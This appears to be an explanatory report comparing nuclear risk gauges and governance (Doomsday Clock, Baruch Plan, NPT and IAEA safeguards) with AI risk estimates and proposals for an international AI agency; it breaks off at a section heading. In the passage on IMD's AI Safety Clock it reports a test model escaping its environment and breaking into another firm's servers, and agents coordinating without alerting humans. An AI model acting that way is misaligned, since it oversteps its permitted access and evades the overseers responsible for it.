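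Specialists in nuclear weapons and security policy are the largest group on the board that sets the Clock. This weakens the complaint in The Dispatch's *Threat Level Midnight Forever* that physicists and biologists have no special ability to predict whether Vladimir Putin will use a nuclear weapon. The complaint about expertise has more force on AI, because the board has had few members who work on the technology.

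### A purpose of persuasion

Pinker calls the Clock a political stunt, citing its founder's stated aim of preserving civilisation by "scaring men into rationality". Krauss and the Bulletin's current president, Alexandra Bell, are open about this purpose. Krauss said scientists have a duty to alert the public and should use emotional tools if they have them. Bell told 404 Media that the Clock is "not just a warning, it's a call to action".

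The Clock is meant to persuade, which gives the board a reason to prefer an alarming setting, though the setting may still be accurate. Later events are unlikely to show that a setting was too alarming, because if no catastrophe happens, the board can always say that people listened. Sandberg notes that the Clock may be a self-defeating prophecy, meaning a warning that helps prevent what it predicts.

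Critics also doubt that the Clock persuades people. Ball argues that a Clock that has never been further than 17 minutes from midnight is like a scale from 1 to 100 that never drops below 99, and that people on permanent red alert stop paying attention. The reporter for 404 Media, who had covered the announcement for a decade, admitted to feeling "numb and cynical" about it. Bell replied that traffic to the Bulletin's website is up and more people are reading about the dangers. Cirincione added that no other symbol gets nearly as much attention. Readership figures show that people notice the Clock, but not that anyone acts differently because of it. Ball's claim that hope motivates people at least as well as fear is also poorly supported, since Ball refers to an extensive literature without naming any of it.

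### Unlike dangers in one number

Sandberg told Live Science in 2016 that the Clock had come to represent such a "grab bag of threats" that its meaning was muddied. Wellerstein (2023), a historian of nuclear weapons, explains in *Nuclear threats?* why climate change in particular is a poor fit. The risk of nuclear war can rise within a week and fall again within a year, while climate change is gradual and has no prospect of a quick resolution. Wellerstein thinks climate change may need its own symbol.

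To add different dangers together properly, the board would need a common unit, such as expected deaths over the next ten years, but it has never adopted one. Gizmodo Australia gives an example from the board's January 2022 statement, in which the board welcomed the extension of New START and also worried about terrorists who wanted biological weapons. To combine these into one reading, the board would have to decide how much the treaty's extension offsets the terrorist threat.

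The best argument for a single number is Holz's point that the dangers affect one another. That is a good reason to study them together, but a reader can't tell from one number whether the four-second move of 2026 was almost entirely about nuclear weapons or whether AI accounted for one of the seconds. The written statement is therefore much more useful than the time on the Clock for comparing AI with nuclear war.

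### The charge of political bias

Conservative writers in the United States have long accused the Bulletin of having a political agenda. A recent version is The American Spectator's *The Doomsday Clock Is Running on Politics, Not Science* (2026), by the sociologist Anne Hendershott, who makes three specific complaints:

- **Iran.** American officials said that the strikes of June 2025 had set the Iranian nuclear programme back by up to two years. Hendershott thinks this should have moved the hands away from midnight.
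- **Missile defence.** The board treats Golden Dome, a system meant to protect the United States, as a danger.
- **North Korea.** The board moved the Clock forward in January 2020, under President Trump, when North Korea had not tested a nuclear weapon for more than two years. It made no comparable move in 2016, under President Obama, when North Korea tested two.

The North Korean example is weaker than it looks. The board did move the Clock 30 seconds closer to midnight in January 2017, after both tests, but Trump's remarks about nuclear weapons were among its main reasons. Several of its reasons for the 2020 setting were unrelated to North Korea, including the end of the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty.

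The full list of settings does not show a consistent bias against Republicans either. Six of the eight moves away from midnight happened under Republican presidents, including the largest, under George H. W. Bush in 1991. The Clock moved towards midnight twice under Bill Clinton, twice under Obama and once under Joe Biden. However, most of the moves away from midnight under Republicans date from the Cold War, when different people ran the Bulletin, so they are weak evidence about the present board.

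The complaints about Iran and missile defence are about strategy. The board fears that both missile defences and the bombing could lead other countries to build nuclear weapons, whereas Hendershott believes that defences protect people and that the bombing removed a threat. Both positions, like the Clock's setting, depend on a theory of what causes nuclear war. Gizmodo Australia similarly argues that in the 1960s a softer policy by one superpower would probably have moved the hands back, but might also have led the other to think it could win a war.

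### From a yearly risk to a longer one

Probability estimates avoid some of these problems because they state an outcome and a period. But they are easy to misread in another way, since a small yearly risk adds up to a large one over a lifetime. Open Nuclear Network's *Atomic Horizons* explains this with flights. If each flight has a 1-in-100 chance of a serious delay, someone who takes 100 flights will probably be seriously delayed at least once.

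If an event has probability *p* each year, the probability that it happens at least once in *n* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A risk of 1 per cent a year for 80 years gives 1 − 0.99⁸⁰, or about 55 per cent. The calculation assumes that the risk stays the same and that one year does not affect the next, which is certainly untrue of international politics, but it shows roughly how a small yearly risk accumulates.

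Sandberg's article gives an estimate of 1.4 per cent a year for the risk of nuclear war, based only on the fact that none happened between 1945 and 2015. Sandberg starts from the position of someone in 1945 who would have found almost any level of risk believable, and lowers the estimate with each year without nuclear war. The result matches Laplace's rule of succession, which gives the chance of an event in the next year as 1/(*n* + 2) after *n* years without it. For 70 years, this is 1/72, or 1.4 per cent.

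The range around this figure is enormous. Sandberg gives a 95 per cent interval from 0.036 to 5.1 per cent a year, which makes the difference between a war that is very unlikely and one that is almost certain:

| Risk each year | Risk over 80 years |
|---|---|
| 0.036% (Sandberg's lower limit) | 3% |
| 1% | 55% |
| 1.4% (Sandberg's central figure) | 68% |
| 5.1% (Sandberg's upper limit) | 98% |

The rule also leaves out everything else people know. For the 81 years without a nuclear war up to the end of 2026, the same formula now gives 1.2 per cent, and it would do so whether the great powers had disarmed or were on the edge of war. The Clock, meanwhile, has moved from three minutes to 85 seconds to midnight.

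Sandberg does not trust the 1.4 per cent and calls such estimates "actively misleading" for dangers that depend on human decisions. At least one of the assumptions behind the number is probably wrong, so it is less exact than it sounds. Researchers can improve on it by counting close calls or studying weak points in command systems, but they may still be missing something fundamental. Sandberg suggests admitting the uncertainty, comparing what is known with a level of risk that people would accept, and calling the nuclear risk "unacceptably high", which is rather close to what the board does.

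### What experts and forecasters estimate

The Forecasting Research Institute, an American organisation, asked large groups for explicit probabilities in two studies. Both studies included subject experts and "superforecasters", people with an unusually accurate record in forecasting competitions.

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in which 169 people estimated the chances of various catastrophes, including nuclear war and AI. The institute defined a catastrophe as an event that killed at least a tenth of humanity within five years, and extinction as one that left fewer than 5,000 people alive. In *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) asked 110 experts and 41 superforecasters about a much smaller disaster, in which nuclear weapons kill at least 10 million people by 2045. The table gives each group's median answer.

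| Study | Outcome | By | Superforecasters | Subject experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Williams and colleagues | Nuclear weapons kill at least 10 million people | 2045 | 1% | 5% |
| 2022 tournament | Nuclear war kills at least a tenth of humanity | 2100 | 4% | 8% |
| 2022 tournament | AI kills at least a tenth of humanity | 2100 | 2% | 12% |
| 2022 tournament | Nuclear war causes extinction | 2100 | 0.07% | 0.55% |
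| 2022 tournament | AI causes extinction | 2100 | 0.4% | 3% |

The superforecasters thought nuclear war about twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity. The experts' estimates were higher for AI, but nuclear specialists answered the question about nuclear war and AI specialists the one about AI, so no single group of experts compared the two risks. Both superforecasters and experts thought AI more than five times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction. This makes sense, because even a very large nuclear war would probably leave survivors somewhere, while a hostile AI system could keep looking for them.

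The superforecasters' answers on nuclear war are not fully consistent. Spread evenly over the years, they come to about 0.05 per cent a year in both studies, although one asked about a war that kills 10 million people and the other about a war that kills a tenth of humanity. The smaller disaster should be clearly more likely, because any war that kills a tenth of humanity also kills 10 million people. The mismatch may arise because the two panels were different, because people expect the danger to grow after 2045, or because people are not very good at telling such small probabilities apart.

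Both sets of figures are far below Sandberg's, and so is the estimate in *Russia-Ukraine Conflict*. Its forecasters put the chance of a full-scale nuclear war beginning in 2022 at 0.35 per cent, which they considered similar to the risk in an average year of the Cold War. They thought an accident or a false alarm was the most likely cause.

For AI, many of the newest figures come from individuals. *There is still time to reset the AI Doomsday Clock* (Tang, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. That is about 1 per cent a year, more than 25 times the yearly rate implied by the AI experts' estimates from 2022. Hubinger is one person and works for a company that builds the technology, so the difference does not show that expert opinion as a whole has moved that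 far. But AI has advanced very quickly since 2022, so an estimate from that year should not carry much weight now. The headline of Bremmer (2026), *AI will kill us all. Or it won't*, adds that the answer depends on whom you ask and when.

People also quote probabilities of different outcomes as if they were interchangeable. Geoffrey Hinton's widely quoted 10 per cent is for human extinction within 30 years without strict regulation. Elon Musk's 20 to 30 per cent is for an "existential" catastrophe, which can include a permanent loss of human control. Holz's 10 or 20 per cent is for loss of control of a superintelligent AI by 2050, an outcome people might survive.

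### Why the estimates differ so much

Even skilled forecasters who answer the same question can disagree enormously about rare events. Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) reports that in March 2022 eight forecasters with excellent records estimated the chance of dying from a Russian nuclear weapon over London in the following month. The highest estimate, 0.02 per cent, was about four million times the lowest, 0.000000005 per cent.

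In both of the institute's studies, the subject experts gave higher probabilities than the superforecasters. One plausible reason is that superforecasters usually start from how often something has happened before, which for global catastrophes is never or almost never, while experts start from the many ways they know it could happen. Another is that people who already fear nuclear war or AI are more likely to make a career of studying it.

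The superforecasters' strong record comes from questions that were settled within months or a few years, and nobody has a record of predicting catastrophes by 2100. Some of the shorter-term AI questions in the 2022 tournament have since been settled, and the superforecasters did badly on them. They gave about a 2 per cent chance that an AI system would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, while the experts gave about 9 per cent. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. Those errors are a reason to doubt the superforecasters' low figures for AI catastrophe, though someone can underestimate how fast a technology improves and still be right that it will not kill a tenth of humanity.

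The nuclear record is thin, but researchers can study two bombed cities, eight decades in which no state has used a nuclear weapon in war, and several close calls such as the Cuban crisis. The weapons have also worked much the same way for most of that time, so researchers can still learn something about false alarms today from one in the 1980s.

AI has nothing comparable. Applying Laplace's rule to it shows how little the past helps. If the count of safe years starts with the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, four years without a catastrophe give an estimate of one in six for the next year. If it starts with the founding of the field in 1956, the estimate is one in 72. The estimates differ twelvefold, and neither starting date is obviously right, since the systems of 1956 could not have killed anyone and those of 2022 were much weaker than today's. Any estimate for AI must therefore rest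 almost entirely on arguments about what future systems will be able to do and whether people can control them.

### The AI Safety Clock

IMD, a business school in Lausanne, has built a clock for AI alone. IMD's *AI Safety Clock* concerns what the school calls uncontrolled artificial general intelligence, meaning capable AI systems that act without human oversight and could do great harm. Midnight is the point at which such systems become dangerous to humanity. The clock uses three indicators:

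- **Sophistication:** how well AI systems reason and solve problems.
- **Autonomy:** how far they can work without human input.
- **Execution:** how much they can affect the physical world, for example through robots, weapons or power grids.

IMD also considers regulation and AI companies' safety policies, which can slow the clock or turn it back. Its staff use their own tool to follow more than 1,000 websites and 3,470 news feeds, and combine the results with expert opinion.

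The school launched the clock in September 2024 at 29 minutes to midnight. On 16 March 2026 it moved the hands from 20 minutes to 18, where they remained in early September. IMD (2026) gives several reasons for the move. Four leading companies had released new models within 25 days, businesses had begun to use AI agents widely, and the Pentagon had announced it would become an "AI-first" force. The European Union was enforcing its AI law while the United States was loosening its rules.

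One of the objections to the Bulletin's clock does not apply to this one, because it covers a single danger and IMD names what it monitors. But IMD's list of recent developments includes job cuts at Amazon and the effect of automation on women's employment, which have little to do with AI escaping human control.

IMD gives no formula or weights, so outsiders cannot work out why four new models and a Pentagon strategy moved the clock by two minutes. Someone still has to decide what the news means, even if counting thousands of news feeds makes the process look more objective than the Bulletin's discussions. Michael Wade, who created the clock, writes in *I Launched the AI Safety Clock* that it is based on "hard data" and that 29 minutes means the world is "about halfway there". This treats the hour before midnight as a scale of progress, on which 18 minutes would be 70 per cent of the way.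 Yet IMD says the clock does not try to predict uncontrolled AI, a task it compares to betting on a lottery that may not have any tickets.

The two clocks cannot be compared with each other either, because the two organisations chose different scales and different meanings for midnight. The AI clock's setting of 18 minutes is slightly further from midnight than the Doomsday Clock was in 1991, at the end of the Cold War, but this does not mean that uncontrolled AI is as remote today as nuclear war was then.

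IMD's clock has also had a test rather like the Cuban crisis. In March, the school said the clock's next move could depend on whether AI models began to coordinate with other AI systems. Tang describes how, in July, a model that OpenAI was testing got out of its test environment and broke into another AI company's servers, and how hundreds of agents worked together without any of them alerting a human. In early September, the clock still stood at 18 minutes to midnight.

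## The Baruch Plan of 1946 and proposals for international control of AI

Many of the scientists who built the atomic bomb wanted an international body to control it, and in 1946 this briefly became American policy. Under the Baruch Plan, which the United States presented to the United Nations that June, an international authority would have taken over the dangerous parts of the nuclear industry worldwide, and the United States would eventually have given up its bombs. The Soviet Union refused, and both countries continued their weapons programmes. Some proposals for AI revive the idea by giving one international body the sole right to train the most capable models. As in 1946, it is difficult to get the country that is behind to trust the terms and the country that is ahead to give up its lead.

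### From Bohr's appeals to an American plan

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr began campaigning for international control before anyone had tested a bomb. He met Winston Churchill in May 1944 and President Franklin Roosevelt that August, and urged them to tell the Soviet Union about the project and open negotiations. He warned that there would otherwise be an arms race. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) describes his goal as an "open world", in which countries would have no nuclear secrets and therefore no reason to suspect one another. Bohr did not explain how control would work in practice, and his diplomacy went badly. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) recounts that he left the meeting with Roosevelt thinking he had made an impression, but had only made Roosevelt wonder whether he was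 a security risk.

American officials took up the idea of international control after the bombing of Hiroshima in August 1945. In November Vannevar Bush, who had run the government's wartime research, proposed three stages. Countries would first share basic science, then admit UN inspectors, and the United States would convert its bombs to peaceful uses only in the last stage. James Byrnes, the secretary of state, had taken a harder line until he found that the bomb did not help him negotiate with the Soviets. In December he took a version of Bush's plan to Moscow, where Stalin agreed to a UN Atomic Energy Commission to study the problem.

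Byrnes asked a committee under Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, and David Lilienthal, who had run a large public electricity agency, to draft a detailed US proposal. Their consultants, led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, did most of the work on the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, which was ready in March 1946.

### Ownership instead of inspection

The committee unanimously rejected a scheme in which countries would promise not to build bombs and inspectors would check. It saw "no prospect of security" in relying on inspection. The same uranium, and many of the same plants, can be used for power stations or bombs, so an inspector who found an enrichment plant would have to judge what its owner meant to do with it. As Emery-Xu and colleagues explain, the committee expected arguments over acceptable uses to wreck any agreement.

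They proposed to avoid the question of intent by changing who could own what:

1. A UN Atomic Development Authority would own and run all uranium and thorium mines, and the plants that turned the ore into nuclear fuel.
2. Only the authority could carry out "dangerous" activities, meaning those with military uses. It would do weapons research of its own, because otherwise, as Los Alamos National Laboratory explains in its history of the report, it might not know enough to recognise a threat.
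3. Countries could still run civilian power stations, under licence and inspection, using fuel that the authority had made hard to turn into a bomb.
4. The United States would hand over its information, its plants and finally its bombs, in stages.

Under these rules, any enrichment plant not run by the authority would be a violation, whatever its owner intended, so inspectors would only have to find it. The authority would also spread its plants among several countries. If the scheme collapsed and governments seized the plants on their territory, the major powers would at least start from a rough balance.

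One weakness of the plan was its reliance on "denaturing" the special fuel, which meant mixing in another form of the same element to make it unsuitable for weapons. The report acknowledged that a country with enough skill could reverse the process. Other scientists and General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, soon called the idea impractical, and it has never worked as hoped. The report also left open whether the UN would destroy the American bombs or keep them. Zaidi and Dafoe think this vagueness was probably deliberate, since the plan's supporters disagreed on the question.

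### Baruch's version and the Soviet reply

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress and conservatives found acceptable, to represent the United States on the new commission. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for Acheson and Lilienthal and made several changes to their plan. Private companies would keep the mining and refining of uranium. The process would begin with a survey of Soviet resources. Any country that broke the rules would face "immediate, swift, and sure punishment", possibly including atomic attack, and the great powers could not veto that punishment in the UN Security Council.

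Baruch presented the plan on 14 June 1946, telling the delegates that they had to choose "between the quick and the dead" (quoted in Williams, 2005). Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, made a very different proposal.

| | Acheson-Lilienthal Report | Baruch Plan | Gromyko Plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| International ownership | All mines and all dangerous plants | Dangerous plants only | None |
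| Enforcement | Openness and cooperation, without immediate punishment | Swift punishment, with no veto | Each country's own laws, with the veto kept |
| End of American bombs | Last stage, with no date for ending production | Last stage, after a survey of Soviet resources | Within three months of the treaty taking effect |

Each side wanted the other to make the first concession. Baruch's plan required the Soviets to reveal their mines and laboratories while the United States kept its bombs and made more. If the Americans then backed out, they would have lost little and learned a lot, which is why Zaidi and Dafoe describe the plan as containing a "hidden U.S. veto". Gromyko's plan required the United States to disarm almost at once and rely on Soviet courts to punish Soviet violations. Historians believe that Moscow never expected the Americans to accept this and proposed it mainly as propaganda.

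The public argument was mostly about the Security Council veto, which hardly mattered. Acheson, the columnist Walter Lippmann and Henry Wallace, the secretary of commerce, all criticised Baruch's insistence on removing it. Wallace pointed out that if one country broke the treaty, the others would be free to respond as they liked, including by war, whatever the Council's voting rules. But Baruch had told the American public so often that removing the veto was essential that he had little room to compromise.

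In December 1946 ten members of the UN Atomic Energy Commission voted for the Baruch Plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto. The Truman administration had given up hope of agreement by mid-1946 and was negotiating for propaganda purposes. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, and the UN dissolved the commission in 1952.

### Why the plan failed

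One explanation for Soviet opposition is that the offer would have frozen the American advantage. Wallace compared the negotiations to a card game in which the Soviets held only two cards, American ignorance of their research and of their uranium. In his view, Baruch was asking to see both before deciding whether to go on playing. The international authority did not reassure Moscow either, because the United States and its allies dominated the UN. A Soviet physicist who advised Gromyko's delegation expected the United States to control any such body in practice.

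The opposite explanation is that Stalin would have rejected any offer. He had committed himself fully to building a Soviet bomb after August 1945, did not seem to fear an arms race and did not want foreign inspectors in the country. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given up the bomb.

Better terms could have helped only if the first explanation is right, but the two are hard to separate. Gromyko added that Stalin understood Truman would not give up atomic weapons either, so Stalin's determination may have been partly a response to the American position.

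Secrecy made a bargain harder because it caused American officials to overestimate their lead. Groves usually told people that the Soviets would need 20 years to build a bomb, partly because he thought the United States could buy up nearly all the world's good uranium. The buying was secret, so few people could challenge him. Bush and a colleague had advised in 1944 that another country could catch up in four years, which was about right. Most of the government did not even know the size of the American arsenal. A January 1946 war plan assumed 196 bombs when the country had about seven.

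American domestic politics also hurt the plan. Byrnes had offended powerful members of Congress by leaving them out of his early diplomacy. Truman picked Baruch largely to satisfy conservatives, and soon regretted it. Meanwhile, the scientists who might have improved the plan spent much of their energy on a fight over whether civilians or the military should run atomic energy at home.

Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the failure had more than enough causes. They think a clearer and better-informed process would probably have failed too, and that changing the result would have taken something drastic, such as Stalin's death in 1945 or equal military strength on both sides. They also warn that this is a single case and that one large shock could have changed the outcome, so they put more weight on how people behaved than on how it ended. Their evidence is much richer on the American side than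 on the Soviet side, but whether fairer terms could have worked depends mainly on what Stalin would have accepted.

### An international monopoly on advanced AI

Emery-Xu and colleagues describe an "International Monopoly" that is the most direct descendant of the Acheson-Lilienthal Report. A single international body would control whatever is needed to build the most powerful AI, and member countries would share the benefits. Advanced chips would replace uranium as the material to be controlled. The body might control the chip supply chain and track where chips go, so that nobody else could assemble enough for the largest training runs.

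The argument about intent also applies to AI. If countries and companies keep large stocks of chips but promise to respect limits, someone has to check whether each training run is permitted. If only the international body may have that much compute, any other large stock of chips breaks the rules, whatever its owner is training. Emery-Xu's group therefore expects a monopoly to need less intrusive monitoring than limits on national projects would.

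This depends on dangerous models continuing to need a lot of compute. The same article cites an estimate that every six months, better algorithms halve the compute needed to train a computer vision model. At that rate, the requirement falls by a factor of 64 in three years. The international body would have to keep lowering its threshold and tracking ever smaller collections of chips, or stay so far ahead that nobody would gain much by cheating.

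Others have proposed similar bodies:

- *MAGIC.* *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) is a plan for one multinational laboratory with the exclusive right to develop advanced AI. Member countries would make cloud-computing companies block any training run above a set size.
- *A CERN for AI.* This would be a joint research centre named after the European particle physics laboratory. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) suggests that rivals could build trust by raising their investments in turn, each responding to the other. It also warns that an oppressive government might capture such a body, and that nobody has agreed on how to run one.
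- *An allied project.* *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a partnership of governments and companies, led by the United States, that would buy the most advanced chips first and carry out most of the largest training runs. Private companies could still train models, but the number of leading projects might fall from about four to one.

AI 2040's *Plan A* is a scenario from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. In it, humanity delays superintelligence until 2040, publishes all AI research and lets dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders. This approach is closer to Bohr's open world than to the Acheson-Lilienthal plan.

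### Fairness to the country that is behind

Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), as summarised by Hatz, argue that the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan because it saw the plan as an attempt to cement American dominance. They conclude that a rival will not see an AI agreement as fair if it locks in one country's technological lead. They argue that the Non-Proliferation Treaty succeeded two decades later because the two superpowers could by then destroy each other and both wanted to stop more countries from getting the bomb. Boudreaux and colleagues think a comparable agreement on AI is unlikely until the major powers share a view of what a stable balance would look like.

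By this standard the allied project does badly, because it would exclude China and give its own members the best chips first. A global monopoly is fairer in principle, but it would probably start with chips, which the United States already restricts to slow China down. Chinese officials could reasonably suspect that an international chip authority was a continuation of those restrictions. Emery-Xu's group adds that international institutions often reflect the balance of power when they were created, and that developing countries would hesitate to trust richer ones with so much control.

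The argument holds even if Stalin would have refused a perfectly fair offer. A government that expects to catch up has little reason to sign away the chance. One that expects to lose the race might accept worse terms, since a share in a joint project is better than nothing. An agreement may therefore be easiest to reach while nobody knows who will win.

Two of the safeguards that Emery-Xu's group discusses would help the weaker party. Large training runs could require a digital "key" from each major power, so that none could start one alone. Or the international body could put its computers where any major power could destroy them with conventional weapons if others took control. Like the 1946 proposal to spread out nuclear plants, these measures are meant to protect each country if the agreement breaks down. But they would offer less protection if someone had already copied the model weights,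 because a copy could run elsewhere.

### Whether the leader would give up its lead

Plans that are fairer to the country behind usually require more of the country ahead. *Plan A* would satisfy a country that wants to catch up, because the countries ahead would publish what they know, but they would lose most of their advantage. The allied project would require much less of the United States and give China almost nothing.

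The Baruch Plan is a discouraging precedent for asking a country to give up a technological lead. In 1946 the United States made a remarkable offer to surrender its nuclear monopoly, but only as the plan's last step. Baruch and his advisers thought they had conceded as much as was safe, and they preferred no deal to a more generous one because they expected the United States to stay ahead for decades. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that Truman insisted the Soviets would "never" get the bomb, and they doubt that any offer could persuade a country with a large lead in AI to give it up.

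AI may make the sacrifice even harder. Once a country can strike back after any nuclear attack, more warheads add little, but Zaidi and Dafoe see no similar point at which more capable AI stops being useful. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* makes the related point that a country either has nuclear weapons or does not, whereas AI's strategic value is a matter of degree.

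That difference could also help negotiators. The United States could not give up half of its monopoly on the bomb, because one Soviet bomb would have ended the monopoly. A country that leads in AI could share some research or slow down for a few months and see whether its rival responds, as in the step-by-step version of a CERN for AI. Most of the lead is also held by private companies, which governments can bind by law more easily than they can bind each other.

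Some AI leaders say they want to slow down. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed a three-step plan to curb AI development (Chen, 2026, *Anthropic's CEO proposes a three-step plan to curb AI development*). This is better than silence, but Truman's government also made an offer that sounded sincere, and the difficulty came when it had to decide who would move first.

### How far a crisis can widen the options

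Zaidi and Dafoe also draw a more hopeful lesson from 1946. A plan that would normally seem naive can become official policy if a technology is spectacularly disruptive and people feel that ordinary politics has failed. Both conditions held after Hiroshima and a world war. Within four months, Byrnes took a plan for international control to Moscow, and even officials who cared mainly about American power gave the idea some support.

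Support for international control did not last long. In February and March 1946, Americans learned of a Soviet spy ring, the Soviet Union missed a deadline over Iran, and Churchill gave his "Iron Curtain" speech. The Acheson-Lilienthal Report, the most carefully worked-out plan, arrived just as trust was collapsing. Officials had already lost time. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, had set out the problem clearly in April 1945, but almost nobody worked on it seriously until the bomb was public.

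People who want international control of AI could therefore prepare detailed plans before a crisis. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) makes a similar case for national rules. It argues that now is a bad time for ambitious global agreements, but that narrow opportunities may open, and the United States could use them best if it already had working domestic rules.

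A crisis can also make violent plans respectable. While only the United States had nuclear weapons, several generals and journalists favoured attacking the Soviet Union before it could build its own, and the philosopher Bertrand Russell, a well-known pacifist, wanted the United States to threaten war. An AI disaster might similarly lead to support for threats or attacks instead of cooperation.

So far, alarm about AI has not produced a treaty like the one Baruch proposed. *Taking control* (2023) set out a timetable in which most of the major AI powers would sign a treaty for a global moratorium within 12 months of the UK's AI Safety Summit in November 2023. Three years after the summit, no such treaty exists. In September 2026, world leaders at the UN called for restraint in the race to superintelligence. *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026), a response from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns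 on AI risk, welcomed the calls but asked for practical solutions.

The Baruch Plan is good evidence that a frightening technology can quickly prompt a radical proposal, but much weaker evidence that such a proposal can succeed, because the fear of atomic war did not change what each side stood to lose by going first. One case cannot prove that an international monopoly is impossible, but its supporters have no successful example to cite. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) concludes that partial, targeted enforcement may be far more feasible than a powerful monopoly. Nuclear history after 1946 fits that view. As Röhrlich notes in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, it took more than a decade after the war to create the first international nuclear authority, and the controls that followed were the ones states would agree to, even where stricter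 ones were available.

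## The Non-Proliferation Treaty, the IAEA and proposals for an AI agency

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, the existing nuclear powers kept their bombs and almost every other country promised not to build any. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check this promise by keeping accounts of uranium and plutonium. They can often tell when declared material goes missing, but they have missed secret programmes. They can also do little when a government shuts them out of key sites, as Iran has since June 2025. Some AI company heads and the UN Secretary-General want a similar agency for AI, and many proposals treat advanced chips as the counterpart of uranium. In late 2026, a few organisations still control the largest collections of chips, but the best freely downloadable models are only months behind the best public ones. An agency that controlled chips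 could therefore slow the spread of dangerous AI but probably could not stop it.

### The treaty's bargain

The IAEA is older than the treaty. President Eisenhower proposed it in his "Atoms for Peace" speech of December 1953, and it began work in 1957, both spreading civil nuclear technology and overseeing it. Röhrlich, a historian of the agency, argues that Eisenhower also wanted to make nuclear technology acceptable despite its risks and to draw public attention away from weapons.

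The treaty took effect in 1970. The five members that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) count as nuclear-weapon states, and all the others as non-nuclear-weapon states. Diplomats call the exchange between the two groups a "grand bargain", as Kamel (2024), in *The Prospects and Limitations of the Nuclear-AI Analogy*, explains. Its terms are:

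- **No new weapon states.** The five may not help anyone else get nuclear weapons. The others may not build or acquire them, and must accept IAEA inspections.
- **Civil technology.** Every member has a right to peaceful nuclear energy, and those with the technology promise to share it.
- **Disarmament.** All members, including the five, promise to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament. The treaty gives no deadline.

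The five have only partly kept the last promise. The world's arsenals are far smaller than in 1986, but none of the five has given up its weapons. Any member can also leave the treaty with three months' notice.

### How safeguards work

Safeguards are the IAEA's accounting and inspections, meant to detect the diversion of nuclear material to weapons. Non-nuclear-weapon states have to accept them on all their nuclear material in peaceful use. The five nuclear-weapon states accept them voluntarily, and only at some of their civil sites.

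Most of the work concerns one form of uranium, uranium-235, which can sustain a chain reaction. It makes up about 0.7 per cent of natural uranium. Enrichment raises that share, typically to about 4 per cent for power stations and to about 90 per cent for bombs. The other bomb material is plutonium, which forms in reactors when uranium absorbs neutrons. The IAEA's safeguards glossary describes the procedure, which goes roughly like this:

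1. The government declares its nuclear material and gives the agency the design of each plant.
2. The agency divides the plant into areas small enough for the operator to measure everything that enters, leaves or stays there.
3. The operator records every transfer and regularly measures the whole stock.
4. Inspectors compare the records with their own counts and measurements, and send samples to a laboratory.
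5. Between visits, cameras record activity, and seals show whether anyone has opened a container.

Inspectors have to expect that an operator might replace real fuel with dummy fuel, or borrow material from another plant until the inspection is over. Full safeguards begin only when uranium is pure enough to make into fuel or to enrich, so they do not cover mines.

The agency plans its inspections around a "significant quantity", roughly the amount of nuclear material that could be enough for a bomb. The table shows this amount, how long the agency thinks a prepared state would need to turn the material into metal bomb parts, and the agency's standard target time for detecting a diversion.

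| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make bomb parts | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 1 to 3 weeks, or 7 to 10 days if already metal | 1 month |
| Plutonium in used reactor fuel | 8 kg | 1 to 3 months | 3 months |
| Highly enriched uranium (20% or more uranium-235), unused | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 1 to 3 weeks, or 7 to 10 days if already metal | 1 month |
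| Low-enriched uranium (under 20%) | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3 to 12 months | 1 year |

These figures partly reflect the IAEA's budget. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, points out that a bomb can be made with less than a significant quantity, and that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kilograms for plutonium, half the IAEA's figure. If the IAEA did the same, it would need to inspect about twice as often, which it cannot afford. Its members therefore treat the number as a political question, and a skilled state might be able to build a bomb with less plutonium than the agency aims to detect.

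### A worked example

Take an imaginary plant that makes reactor fuel from plutonium. It starts the year with 300 kilograms, receives 900 and ships 850, so 350 should be left. At the end of the year the operator measures 347. The gap is the "material unaccounted for":

(300 + 900 − 850) − 347 = 3 kg

The 3-kilogram gap could have arisen without theft, because scales and laboratory tests are never exact and some plutonium sticks to pipes and filters. Inspectors therefore ask how large a gap these errors would normally produce. Suppose the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 kilograms, and the inspectors accept one false alarm in every 20 balances. They would then investigate any gap above about 3.3 kilograms (1.645 × 2), so this plant passes. If someone had taken a significant quantity of 8 kilograms, the gap would trigger an investigation about 99 per cent of the time.

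In a plant ten times as large with the same percentage errors, the standard deviation is 20 kilograms and the alarm level is about 33 kilograms. The theft of 8 kilograms would then raise the alarm only about 11 per cent of the time, compared with a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm when nothing is missing. Inspectors at large plants therefore rely heavily on seals, cameras and more frequent balances.

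### What safeguards detected and missed

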